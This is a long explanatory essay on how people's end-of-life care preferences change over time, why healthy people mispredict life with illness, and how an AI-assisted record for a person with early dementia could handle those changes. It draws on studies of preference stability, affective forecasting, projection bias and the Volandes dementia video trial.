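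Research on everyday-care scales is the best guide to interviewing someone in the early stages of dementia. An AI interviewer could ask short, concrete questions about daily life, one at a time, and return to the important ones on another day. A relative could sit in, as Ruth's daughter did, as long as the person also has a chance to answer alone. If the person's answers to a dilemma keep changing, the AI should record that instead of choosing the most recent answer.

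## How often recorded preferences change

Ruth's record was nine years old when her daughter needed it. A proxy who relies on an old record assumes that the person would have kept giving the same answers for as long as they had capacity. Researchers have tested this by asking people about their future care two or more times, and the two main reviews of these studies seem to contradict each other.

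*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies with enough data to calculate the share. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies published after 2014, with 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference. Like Sudore and Fried, Murali and colleagues concluded that planning should prepare people for decisions in the moment.

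### Why the reviews disagree

In the earlier review, Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were generally more stable among inpatients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without a serious illness. This is evidence against the seemingly obvious explanation for the reviews' different results, which is that the later review covered only seriously ill patients, whose health and hopes can change within weeks.

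The reviews' definitions of change explain more of the difference in their results. Auriemma and colleagues used either the percentage of people whose preferences were stable or the percentage of preferences that stayed the same. On the second measure, someone who answers ten questions twice and changes one answer has 90% stable preferences. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if any preference changed during the study, and when a study reported several percentages, they used the highest. However, a few of the studies they included classified patients who dropped out as stable, which lowers the percentage counted as unstable.

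The number of interviews also matters. Studies in the 2025 review assessed patients between two and seven times, and each extra interview gives a patient another chance to change. Suppose that 15% of people change their answer between one interview and the next, and that each interval is independent of the others. Five interviews contain four intervals, so the share who change at least once is:

*1 − 0.85⁴ = 0.48, or 48%*

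After two interviews, 85% of these people would appear stable, but after five, nearly half (48%) would appear unstable. In real people, changes in one interval are not fully independent of changes in another. If the same few people account for most of the changes, the total will be lower than 48%.

The same group of patients can therefore support both conclusions. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues found that 81% of patients had a stable preference over one month, but 32% had changed at least once by the third month. The number interviewed fell from 104 to 44, so the later figure is less certain. In Singapore, researchers interviewed 200 patients with advanced heart failure every four months for up to two years. A policy brief from Duke-NUS, the medical school that ran the study, reports that 64% changed their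 preferred type of care at least once and 66% changed where they wanted to die.

### Slips, moods and changes of mind

Some of these changes probably happen because people misread questions, pick the wrong box or hesitate between two answers they like equally, not because they change their minds. In the earlier retest of the everyday preferences inventory, at least a third of nursing home residents' answers changed within a week, probably for reasons like these.

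If people never change their minds about a yes-or-no question but slip and give the wrong answer 8.2% of the time, two of their answers will differ about 15% of the time, just like those of the people in the example above. The table compares the two groups, assuming that people who really change their minds are as likely to switch from yes to no as from no to yes.

| Interviews | Real changes: at least one change | Real changes: last answer differs from first | Slips only: at least one change | Slips only: last answer differs from first |
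|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 48% | 38% | 35% | 15% |
| 7 | 62% | 44% | 45% | 15% |

After five interviews, slips alone would make 35% of people's preferences look unstable. For a proxy, comparing the first and last answers is more useful because it shows whether the old record still matches the person's latest view. Even when the changes are real, about 10% of people have changed their answer and returned to the original by the fifth interview.

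Murali and colleagues found that each extra assessment was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients whose recorded preferences changed. In the table, the average rise per extra interview, from two to five interviews, is 11 points if the changes are real and nearly 7 if they are all slips. The regression estimate is closer to the second figure, but it came from only 15 studies, and its 95% confidence interval of 2 to 12 points includes both.

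The time between interviews offers a better test. If people only make slips, their answers should differ as often after a month as after five years, whereas real changes should accumulate. The evidence conflicts. Murali and colleagues found no significant link between instability and either the time between assessments or the length of follow-up, and they mention one study in which fewer than a quarter of patients changed their goals over six years. However, Lockhart, Ditto, Danks and colleagues found that older adults' judgements of whether various states of health were better or worse than death became less stable as the time between interviews increased. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a US government summary of that study, reports results for severe states that included coma and being unable to reason or remember. Between a quarter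 and a third of participants who first rated such a state as worse than death later rated it as better than death.

A person's mood may lead them to give an answer that they mean at the time but might not stand by a week later. In *Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions*, Sharman (2011) put participants into a good or bad mood and asked which treatments they would want in situations such as a coma. Four weeks later, she put them into the same mood or the opposite one and asked again. Being in a bad mood when asked encouraged people to change their decisions. Murali and colleagues also cite a study that measured terminally ill patients' will to live every 12 hours and found that it fluctuated with their health and emotions.

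Asking twice takes little effort and protects against slips. If 8% of answers are wrong and yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a single answer is right 92% of the time, but two matching answers are right about 99% of the time. This assumes that the errors are independent. Two interviews during the same bad week could easily record the same mood, so the second should wait until the person feels different.

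### Whether values last longer than treatment choices

Murali and colleagues found no difference between how often patients changed their treatment preferences and how often they changed their goals, meaning broad medical aims such as extending life or reducing pain. This counts against a directive that sets one goal for each stage of dementia, but it does not establish whether people keep caring about independence, privacy or their religion. If they do, even as they change their minds about treatments such as ventilators, a record of values would stay useful for longer than a list of treatments.

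Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020), in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, asked about a wider range of aims. They gave questionnaires to 82 frail people in South London, with a median age of 84, who had recently been acutely ill. At the start and again after 12 and 24 weeks, participants rated the importance of six aims from 0 to 4 and named the most important one. Between 80% and 86% gave stable ratings to each of five aims: improving quality of life, staying independent, being comfortable, supporting the people close to them and staying out of hospital. Only 61% gave stable ratings to extending life. Yet 82% of participants changed which aim they named as most important.

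The ratings probably understate change, and the rankings probably overstate it. The researchers called a rating stable if it moved by no more than one point, even if it fell from 3, which they counted as important, to 2, which they did not. Most participants also rated the five steadier aims near the top of the scale. In the ranking, someone who cares almost equally about independence and comfort may swap them without caring less about either. The rankings were still more consistent than chance, since people choosing at random among six aims would change their top choice about 83% of the time, and these participants changed it at 66% of opportunities. The researchers had not measured how consistently people answer these questions over a few days, so nobody knows how often an answer changed when the preference had not.

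The low figure for extending life matters most for decisions like the one about Ruth's pneumonia. Participants disagreed from the start, and their ratings moved in both directions. Some felt they had already led a full life and were ambivalent about living longer. A proxy should therefore be especially cautious with an old statement about length of life, even if the rest of the record looks settled.

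*Same, same, but different?* (Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman, 2021), a Swedish study that used an adapted pack of Go Wish cards, compared people's choices with the reasons behind them. The researchers interviewed 52 people living in the community (median age 74) twice, 5.5 to 12 months apart. At each interview, participants ranked their ten most important cards. The median overlap between the two sets was 60%, with a range of 20% to 80%. Two random sets of ten from the 37 printed cards would overlap by about 27% on average, though the proper comparison is somewhat higher because nearly everyone likes cards such as being free of pain. Even so, the typical participant replaced four of their ten priorities within a year. Neither a change in self-rated health nor the time between interviews explained who changed more.

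The researchers then compared what 12 of the participants had said about their cards, and the reasons seemed steadier than the rankings. At both interviews, one participant attributed their fear of breathlessness to being locked in a hot, dark drying closet as a child. Another ranked trusting their doctor highly at the first interview, because a good doctor would also deal with pain and anxiety, but chose pain and anxiety as separate cards at the second. A third dropped the card about funeral arrangements after making them. Someone who saw only the rankings would think these last two people had changed their priorities.

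This is weak evidence that reasons last longer, though it is encouraging for anyone recording a life story. One researcher did most of the analysis, discussing it with her colleagues, and then checked the other interviews for anything that contradicted it. The study did not score the stability of reasons numerically, so there is no figure to compare with the 60%. Two explanations are also more likely to sound alike than two lists are to match, because a phrase such as "I don't want to be a burden" covers many different wishes. Still, the interviews show why a record should include reasons. If Ruth dropped "cooking when I want" from her list, her daughter would need to know whether Ruth had stopped enjoying it or had assumed that nobody would take it away.

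The reasons that recurred most clearly came from strong experiences, firm opinions or long habits. Ruth's objection to homes that wake everyone at six is of this kind, because it comes from two years of looking after her mother. Her willingness to risk a fall was her answer to a dilemma she first considered that afternoon, so it would be less surprising if she changed her mind about it.

### What predicts a change

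Bad news about health seems the likeliest trigger, but the findings are inconsistent. Auriemma and colleagues identified nine studies that tracked changes in health and found no consistent relationship with changes in preference. Individual studies also disagree:

- *Pain.* In an American survey of 5,646 older adults, Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, found that those whose pain had worsened had 3.77 times the odds of changing their living will to limit treatment. In a cohort of 85 older people in Granada, *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment (2013)* found no effect of how people perceived their pain.
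- *Hospital stays.* Malhotra (2021) found that patients with advanced cancer were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home if they had been in hospital in the previous six months. Hospital stays had no effect in Granada.
- *Other events.* In Granada, illness and the death of a relative did predict change.

Part of the explanation may be that illness changes people's preferences mainly when it changes what they expect. In the interviews by Etkind and colleagues, preferences mostly changed after people came to understand their own health differently. One woman had strongly wished to stay at home but came to prefer a care home once she noticed how much time she was spending in hospital. Another changed her rating of independence from 4 to 2 when she realised she could no longer cope alone. Participants who had already thought about getting worse tended to keep the same preferences. Murali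 and colleagues found three studies in which patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their minds. Adapting to illness can also change preferences, in ways that people rarely foresee.

Low mood also predicts change over longer periods. Separate studies in the 2025 review linked changes to depression, hopelessness and distress. None of the studies that looked at age or sex found that either made a difference.

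Planning ahead may not keep preferences stable. Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were more stable among people who had taken part in advance care planning, but Murali and colleagues found no clear effect. I.M. Matters (2012), a publication of the American College of Physicians, describes a study in which nearly half the patients were inconsistent over two years about treatment that could save their lives but leave them bedridden or cognitively impaired. Having an advance directive made no difference to their consistency. People with firm views may be more likely to plan, which would explain what Auriemma and colleagues found even if planning itself has no effect.

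In the 2014 review, refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, which supports writing firm refusals as rules. But in one small study in the later review, patients who initially wanted less intensive treatment were more likely to change their goals. Another study found that people with no clear preference about where to die were the most likely to change, while those who wanted to die at home were the least likely. Knowing how sure the person was when they answered would therefore help a proxy.

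People's own forecasts of whether their preferences will change are less helpful. Some of Etkind's participants expected their preferences to stay the same but changed them on the questionnaires, and others expected to change and did not. If Ruth had written "I will never feel differently about this" at 71, her daughter would learn how strongly Ruth felt then, but little about whether Ruth would still feel that way at 77.

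### Forgetting the earlier choice

People may not know when they have changed their minds. Sharman and colleagues (2008) asked 401 people over 65 which life-sustaining treatments they would want if they became seriously ill, then asked them a year later to recall their wishes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills*, about a third had changed their minds, and most of those people did not think they had.

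This undermines the usual safeguard, in which people update their directive whenever they change their minds. Someone who believes they have always wanted tube feeding has no reason to look for a form on which they once refused it. If asked "Is this still right?" without being shown the form, someone who now disagrees with it could sincerely say yes.

False memories also affect the evidence that relatives give. If Ruth, at 77, told her daughter that she had always said she would go to hospital for something treatable, her daughter might reasonably repeat this to the doctor. Although the remark would be good evidence of Ruth's view at 77, it would be poor evidence of her view at 71. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) warn in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* that false memories may also distort studies in which people look back and explain how their wishes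 have developed.

### When to review a record

Robinson and colleagues examined 39 studies of people aged roughly 60 and over and concluded that the evidence does not make clear how often a person should review their record, which parts to cover or which patients to put first. More than half of the preferences measured in these studies concerned particular treatments, and only two studies specifically recruited people over 80.

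Two of the cohorts give such different rates of change that we can conclude little from them about a record as old as Ruth's. In Granada, 86% of participants kept the same preferences for 18 months. If that rate continued, about 40% would keep them for nine years. In the American survey by Lou and colleagues, 700 of the 5,646 participants changed their answer within eight years, which would leave about 86% unchanged after nine. The Granada figure probably counts some answering mistakes as changes. The American survey asked whether people had requested limits on treatment in a living will, so it may miss those who changed their minds but not the document. Neither figure is a forecast for Ruth, and they are too far apart to justify an expiry date for recorded preferences.

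A fixed schedule would still catch changes that no obvious event prompted. In *Attitudes to earlier advance care planning*, an interview study published this year, some people wanted to review their decisions at regular intervals, while others preferred to wait until their health changed. Doing both seems sensible. A yearly review is a reasonable choice for an older person, though no trial supports that interval over any other. The person should also review the record after a hospital stay, a serious diagnosis, a bereavement, a lasting change in pain or new information about their prognosis. If they are distressed at the time, they can record what they think then and answer again a few weeks later. *The ACP-ASC model*, also from this year, treats these repeated conversations and updates as part of planning rather than a later stage.

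The risk of false memory suggests that the person should begin the review by answering the main questions without seeing their old answers, so that the earlier wording does not influence them. They should then see both versions and explain whether any difference comes from ticking the wrong box, understanding the question differently or changing their mind. If they changed their mind, they should say what changed it.

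Each answer needs its own date, because someone may review their wishes about hospital care and leave the section on money untouched for years. Each entry should also include the exact question, the person's reason, how sure they were, and a note on their health and mood. Old answers should stay in the record, marked as replaced. If the person kept overwriting a single file, it would show only the latest date, and readers couldn't tell how long the person had held a view.

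An AI system could carry out these reviews cheaply, but if it asked the same question every month and counted each different answer as a change of mind, it would eventually label almost anyone unstable. It should count a change only when the new answer persists over several weeks and comes with a reason. Otherwise, it should show the different answers without treating them as a change of mind. Repeated questions can also influence the answers. If the system keeps asking Ruth whether she is still sure about staying at home, she may start to doubt it.

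Suppose Ruth had reviewed her record at 74 and 77 and both times, before seeing her old answer, repeated that she would risk a fall to stay at home for as long as she knew it was her home. Her daughter could rely on that answer more than on one given once at 71, although she would still have to weigh the danger of Ruth going out at night. Suppose also that Ruth was afraid of hospital at 71 but wrote at 77, after a friend recovered from pneumonia on a ward, "I'd go in for something they can fix." Her daughter should give the later entry more weight than the older fear because it has a date, a reason and a situation close to the one she now faces, but she should also ask the doctor whether Ruth's pneumonia can be fixed.

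A review is most urgent after a diagnosis of dementia, while the person can still understand and weigh the decisions in the record, because they may lose that ability before the next yearly review. Once Ruth has lost capacity for a decision, a new preference about it is no longer an ordinary update, and whether it should count against the record is a separate question.

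## Why people mispredict life with illness

A person can give the same answer for years and still be wrong about what life with an illness would be like. At 71, Ruth wrote that she would hate to be "managed", but nobody had ever managed her, so she was predicting how it would feel. Psychologists call this affective forecasting. People usually expect an illness or disability to make them more miserable than those who have the condition say they are. Many overlook adaptation, the partial or full return of well-being after the condition begins. A proxy that follows a person's refusal may therefore be acting on a mistaken prediction of how the person would feel.

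### The gap between patients and healthy people

*Decision-making strategies* cites two early comparisons of ratings on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Healthy people rated life on dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. People without a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag) rated life with one at 0.80, while people who had one rated it at 0.92.

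The patients might have been exaggerating, perhaps to reassure their carers or because they remembered their best moments. To find out, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, measured people's moods as they happened. They matched 49 patients who had dialysis three times a week with 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random several times a day, and at each beep they rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

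The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy group's was 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The healthy group then imagined being on dialysis and predicted an average mood of −0.38. Most were told to imagine they had already been on it for at least a year, which gave them a reason to consider adaptation. They expected dialysis to lower their mood by about one point, but the measured difference between the groups was 0.13. The true difference could be as large as about 0.3, still far smaller than they expected.

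The patients judged their own moods accurately but did not realize how much they had adapted to kidney disease. They thought their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never had the disease, well above what the healthy group reported.

Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, which could have left out the unhappiest. To check, Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to patients who had declined, and their average mood was similar (0.74). A weekly average can also hide bad days. *Diurnal and Daily Symptom Variation in Patients with End Stage Kidney Disease* reports heavier symptoms on dialysis days. In *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue*, which draws on the same trial, many of the 156 patients were more tired and in a worse mood after a session. Someone deciding about dialysis should hear how patients feel on dialysis days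 and after sessions, as well as their average mood.

### Attention to what is lost

A healthy person who imagines dialysis will think of the needles, the machine and the strict diet, but is less likely to think of the phone calls, television programmes and family arguments that would continue as before. People exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to, which psychologists call the focusing illusion.

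Experiments on illness have not supported this explanation well. If narrow attention caused the gap, people should rate life with illness higher after thinking about the rest of life. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin report in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* that Peter Ubel and colleagues tried many ways of widening people's attention, and that these lowered the ratings. In *Effect of Assessment Method on the Discrepancy between Judgments of Health Disorders*, Baron, Asch and colleagues asked people to rate several aspects of a disorder separately, and the gap, if anything, grew. Perhaps considering more parts of life gives people more things to imagine the illness spoiling.

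Healthy people also have trouble telling degrees of illness apart. In *It must be awful for them*, people with lung disease rated mild and severe cases quite differently when their own health fell between the two. Healthy people, whose own health was better than in either case, rated the two much more similarly. At 71, Ruth might have seen little difference between moderate and advanced dementia. If she refused treatment "in dementia" while picturing someone who could no longer speak, her refusal would fit her poorly at 80, when she can still say that she likes her kitchen.

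### Neglect of adaptation

One explanation is that healthy people focus on the onset of a condition and forget that people can adjust to it emotionally (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2005, *Considering Adaptation in Preference Elicitations*). They imagine the first terrible week and assume the following years will feel the same.

The strongest evidence comes from following the same people over time. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later, with and without one. Patients still without a transplant after a year were better off than they had predicted, while those who had received one were worse off than they had predicted. Differences between patients and healthy people can't explain this result, because the study compares each patient's forecast with that patient's own later report.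 The result shows that people can be too hopeful about a treatment as well as too gloomy about an illness.

Even people who have lived with a condition may misjudge what life with it is like after they recover. In *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues surveyed 195 people who had had a colostomy, including 100 whose colostomy had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. They used a time trade-off, which asks how much of their remaining life people would give up to live the rest without the condition. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as people who had never had one. The researchers suggest that former patients relied on a general theory of how bad colostomies are rather than on an accurate memory.

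Some people whose colostomies were reversed may have remembered the experience correctly. In *Happily hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed patients for six months after the operation and found that those with permanent colostomies adapted, while those expecting a reversal did not. The people who had reversals could therefore have had a worse time than those who kept their colostomies. The 2006 survey compared different people at one point in time, so it cannot separate inaccurate memories from worse experiences. Either way, a proxy should be cautious when a person has recorded "I've been through that and I'd never do it again", and should ask how long the person lived with the condition and whether they expected it to end.

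### Calm and distressed states

People also find it hard to predict what they will want when they are hungry, frightened or in pain. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Some would receive it in the late afternoon, when they would probably be hungry, and others straight after lunch.

| When the snack would arrive | Chose an unhealthy snack while hungry | Chose an unhealthy snack while full |
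|---|---|---|
| Late afternoon (hungry) | 78% | 56% |
| After lunch (full) | 42% | 26% |

The workers knew that hunger would change what they wanted, since more of them chose chocolate or crisps for the late afternoon. But their hunger when choosing also affected the choice, although it had nothing to do with how hungry they would be the following week.

Serious illness seems to produce a similar gap. In a survey published in 1990, Maurice Slevin and colleagues asked 106 people in London with newly diagnosed cancer and 100 matched people without cancer whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy in return for three more months of life. Forty-two percent of the patients said yes, compared with 10% of the people without cancer. The survey also included doctors, and 6% of the cancer specialists and none of the radiotherapists would have accepted.

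The patients had been diagnosed recently, so gradual adaptation to cancer probably doesn't explain their answers. For them, three months had become a large share of the life they might have left. The doctors knew far more about chemotherapy than the public but answered much as the public did, which suggests that information alone doesn't lead healthy people to answer as patients do. The survey can't show which group judged better. Fear may have led some patients to accept a treatment they would regret, while the healthy group may have undervalued three months they did not expect to need.

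Ruth was 71 and felt well when she completed her record. With pneumonia, she may be breathless and frightened, and may want relief more urgently than she could have imagined then. But she may also find an unfamiliar ward more frightening than she expected, so her daughter can't choose a treatment just by knowing that Ruth may have mispredicted her feelings.

### The "end of history" illusion

Illness aside, people may underestimate how much they will change as they get older. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as security and success. Some also answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared people of each age with people ten years older, who were describing the same decade of life. The younger group predicted less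 change than the older group remembered. The difference was smaller among older participants but persisted in those over 50.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves, so older participants may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues could partly answer this for personality, though they had no such check for values. Another project had tested the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.52 for measured change, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. People therefore remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little.

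Berreby reported a subtler objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, that someone can expect to change without knowing how. If each of five favourites, such as a type of music and a hobby, has a 40% chance of changing, the best guess for each is that it will stay the same, even though two of the five should change on average. Likewise, when rating their values, a person who expects the importance of security to change over ten years, but cannot tell in which direction, may sensibly repeat today's rating.

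The supplement to the original paper supports Ellenberg. Participants answered the questions about favourites on a four-point scale, from certainly the same to certainly different. The researchers reduced these answers to "same" or "different" and reported a standardised effect of −0.19, but the effect was −0.06 on the original scale. However, when they asked 1,163 other people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without naming any trait, people still predicted less change than others remembered. The illusion is probably real but smaller for particular preferences than the main result suggests. Nobody in the study was over 68, so it is only a loose guide to Ruth between 71 and 80.

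### Projection bias in numbers

Loewenstein and colleagues combined most of these errors in one formula. They argue that people usually know which way their feelings will change but underestimate how far. A forecast therefore falls between how the person will really feel and how they feel now:

*predicted value = (1 − a) × value as judged in the future state + a × value as judged now*

The number *a* measures the bias. At 0 the forecast is perfect, and at 1 the person assumes their present outlook will never change.

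Consider a man with failing kidneys who is deciding in advance about dialysis. Once he is used to it, he would value that life at 0.7 on the scale from death to perfect health. From where he stands now, he values it at 0.3. If *a* is 0.5, he predicts:

*0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5*

He considers the treatment worth its burdens only if he can expect a life rated at least 0.6. He forecasts 0.5, so he refuses. With the same facts and threshold, a correct forecast of 0.7 would have led him to accept. Any *a* above 0.25 brings his forecast below 0.6 and leads him to refuse.

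Treatment decisions can depend on whose values are used. Boyd (1990) compared surgery that leaves a cancer patient with a colostomy with radiotherapy that avoids one. The expected value of each treatment depended substantially on whether the ratings came from people with colostomies or patients without them.

An AI proxy can't reliably reverse the formula to recover the "true" value, because nobody knows an individual's *a*. If the man's record gives a forecast of 0.5 and a present value of 0.3, a proxy that assumes *a* is 0.5 would calculate 0.7. But if his *a* was really 0.25, the answer would be about 0.57, which is below his threshold, and his refusal would have been correct by his own standard. Even within the snack experiment, if the percentages stand in for values, *a* varies from about 0.42 for people who were full to 0.31 for people who were hungry. The proxy should tell the family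 that the forecast may be too low and leave the recorded figure unchanged.

### Choices in real and imagined states

Older patients are more willing to accept treatment in their current health than when they imagine being in worse health. González-González, Schmucker and colleagues (2020), in *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, reviewed 22 studies of 3,243 older patients with two or more long-term conditions. On average, 67% would accept CPR in their current health (confidence interval 46% to 83%), compared with 47% if their health got worse (24% to 72%). Both averages are very uncertain, and the second comes from only two studies.

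In a study of dialysis patients, 2% said they would probably or definitely stop dialysis in their current health, compared with 15% if they had a moderate stroke and 33% if they had dementia. In another study, 69% of patients who preferred relieving discomfort to extending life still wanted CPR in their current health, but only 21% wanted it if they came to depend on others.

Projection bias predicts this pattern, because people who are already ill have adapted to their own condition but not to the next one. Most of these patients were living with health problems that a younger person might dread. But the pattern would also appear if people forecast perfectly and wanted less treatment in worse health. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the same people again after they reached the state they had imagined, which is very hard with dementia.

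Experience does not always make treatment more acceptable. González-González and colleagues include interviews with 12 people with severe lung disease. Six had been on a ventilator in the previous year, and all six said they would not go through it again. Adapting to an illness may make survival more attractive without making a particular treatment easier to bear.

### What mood scores leave out

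Illness may change how people use a rating scale. A patient whose standards have fallen might call an afternoon "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues could not rule this out, though they thought it unlikely to explain much. Baron and colleagues found that defining the points on the scale more precisely did not reduce the gap between patients and healthy people, which supports Riis and colleagues' view.

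A more serious difficulty is that people care about more than their mood. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, asked colostomy patients to imagine that they had ten years to live. The median patient would have given up 18 months of that time to have normal bowel function, although the patients' moods were close to those of healthy people. A healthy person who dreads a colostomy may therefore overestimate how miserable it would make them but be right that they would rather not have one. Loewenstein and Ubel mention meaning and capabilities as things people value that have little effect on their happiness.

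Ruth's hip fracture shows the same difference in the other direction. She correctly predicted that she would hate being in hospital, but she still concluded that she had been a fool to wait. If a person records "I couldn't bear that", the record needs to make clear whether they were predicting unhappiness, which may be a mistake, or objecting to a way of living that they would reject even if they were cheerful. It is a separate, moral question how much that objection should count if the person turns out to be cheerful.

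Some conditions also allow little adaptation. Severe depression is an obvious example, since low mood is part of the illness. Baron and colleagues found that patients do not always give higher ratings than healthy people, and that the size of the gap varies between disorders. *Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) reviewed research on noise, imprisonment, bereavement and disability, and discussed circumstances that help or hinder adjustment. People seem to expect to get used to noise but then become more irritated by it, which matters for someone choosing a room in a care home.

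New patients can misjudge their own progress too. In *After Adversity Strikes*, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011) studied people soon after a misfortune, including 54 with new amputations. They note that earlier researchers had not asked for forecasts at this stage. Patients with new disabilities sometimes expect more improvement over the following months than they get, so a proxy should not assume that every forecast is too pessimistic.

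It is harder to tell how well people adapt to dementia. Permanence helped the colostomy patients adapt, and dementia is permanent, but it also keeps getting worse. Adjusting to dialysis involves learning a routine and remembering that last week was bearable, and dementia makes both harder. It can also reduce a person's awareness of what they have lost, which may spare them some distress. Riis and colleagues excluded people with dementia, so their results can't show how these effects balance.

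### How people with dementia rate their own lives

People with mild or moderate dementia can often describe their own quality of life. The QOL-AD, a widely used questionnaire that Rebecca Logsdon and colleagues developed for Alzheimer's disease, has 13 items, including mood, memory, friends, living situation and ability to do things for fun. In an interview, the person rates each item from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), giving a total between 13 and 52. A carer rates the same items separately.

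People with dementia usually rate their quality of life higher than their carers rate it. Dialysis patients likewise rate their lives higher than healthy people imagine, and part of the cause may be the same. For example, a daughter notices that her mother no longer reads or cooks from a recipe, while her mother may be enjoying the radio. Carers who are depressed or exhausted by caring also tend to rate the person's life lower.

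The carer may still be right about some things. A person who has forgotten last week's fall may rate their health as good, and someone who dislikes complaining may say that everything is fine. But lost insight does not seem to fully explain self-ratings, because they should then rise steadily as the disease progresses, and studies have not consistently found that they do. In a 2009 review, Sube Banerjee and colleagues found that quality of life in dementia was consistently linked to depression but not to the severity of cognitive impairment. Treating low mood might therefore help a person more than their family expects.

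These ratings are much less informative about advanced dementia, because people who can no longer answer drop out of the studies. Carers and staff then have to judge quality of life from facial expressions, appetite, restlessness and responses to company. Good scores among people who can still answer do not support the common fear that life with dementia is miserable from diagnosis, but they also do not prove that life remains good later.

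At 80, Ruth could probably answer many of the QOL-AD's questions. Her daughter could complete the form too and look closely at any item Ruth rated much higher. If that item was Ruth's living situation, her daughter should ask whether Ruth had forgotten the danger of the gas or whether her own worry about the house had lowered her rating. Ruth's ratings would describe her life at home but could not predict how she would feel in a care home. Her daughter would have to predict that herself, and she too would tend to picture the first bad week.

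### Can people make better forecasts?

Since widening people's attention did not work, Ubel and colleagues tried drawing attention to adaptation directly, by asking people to recall an upsetting event and how their feelings about it had changed over time. Afterwards, people gave higher estimates of quality of life with a disability. *Decision-making strategies* notes that this narrowed the gap between healthy people and patients.

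This is useful evidence that people mispredict partly because they neglect adaptation. It is less clear that the exercise makes any one person's forecast more accurate. People may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, and an exercise that raised everyone's estimates would mislead those who adapt badly. Someone recording their values could do the exercise, which takes a few minutes, provided the record keeps their answers from before and after it.

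Patients' own accounts may help more. *Breast cancer survivors` recollection of their quality of life* cites research in which people made better forecasts when they relied on others who had recently had the same experience. Recency is important because former and current colostomy patients rated the same condition so differently. Ruth could have talked to two or three people who had moved into a care home within the past year, including someone who disliked it, before she ruled out ever living in one.

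People could also learn from their own past forecasts, but *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* reports that their memories of those forecasts are biased towards how they feel now, and that reminding them of their real forecasts helped them learn. A values record could store these forecasts. If Ruth had written down how she expected to feel a month after an operation or a bereavement, she could have compared that with how she actually felt, and her daughter would have some evidence of how reliable Ruth's forecasts were.

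### The dementia video

The best-known attempt to help people picture dementia is a randomised trial that Angelo Volandes and colleagues published in 2009. They recruited 200 people aged 65 or over from primary care clinics around Boston. Everyone heard a description of advanced dementia, and 94 also watched a two-minute film of a woman with the disease and her two daughters. She could not talk with them, walk or feed herself. Participants then said what care they would want in that condition.

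| | Description only | Description and film |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 106 | 94 |
| Chose comfort care | 64% | 86% |
| Chose limited treatment | 19% | 9% |
| Chose to prolong life | 14% | 4% |
| Unsure | 3% | 1% |
| Changed their choice within six weeks | 29% | 6% |

Volandes and colleagues had good reasons to think that the film informed people. Viewers knew more about advanced dementia afterwards, and few changed their minds. Their choices were more stable than those of people who only heard a description, partly because most viewers had chosen the same option. If each group's answers were shuffled at random between the two interviews, about 53% of those who only heard the description would appear to change their choice, compared with 25% of the viewers. The viewers changed about a quarter as often as chance would predict, and the others a little over half as often. The film therefore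 probably made choices firmer, but by less than the raw difference between the groups.

A firm choice can still be mistaken. Both groups had heard the same disabilities described, so the film mainly added a vivid picture of them. It showed the woman as a visitor would see her, with the focus mostly on what she had lost, and could not show how she felt. Research on adaptation suggests that healthy people mispredict life with illness when they judge it from this outside view. A striking image might also be easier to remember six weeks later, whether or not it was typical.

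The film was probably both informative and persuasive. Many people have never met anyone with advanced dementia, and a verbal description may leave them imagining mild forgetfulness. But we can't tell from one film of one woman how much of the 22-point rise in comfort care came from correcting that mistake. Researchers could find out by showing different viewers accurate films of people with equally advanced dementia who were calm, distressed, alone or responding to music. If viewers made similar choices whichever film they saw, it would be fairer to say that seeing the disease had informed them, but very different choices would mean that the selection of scenes had strongly influenced them.

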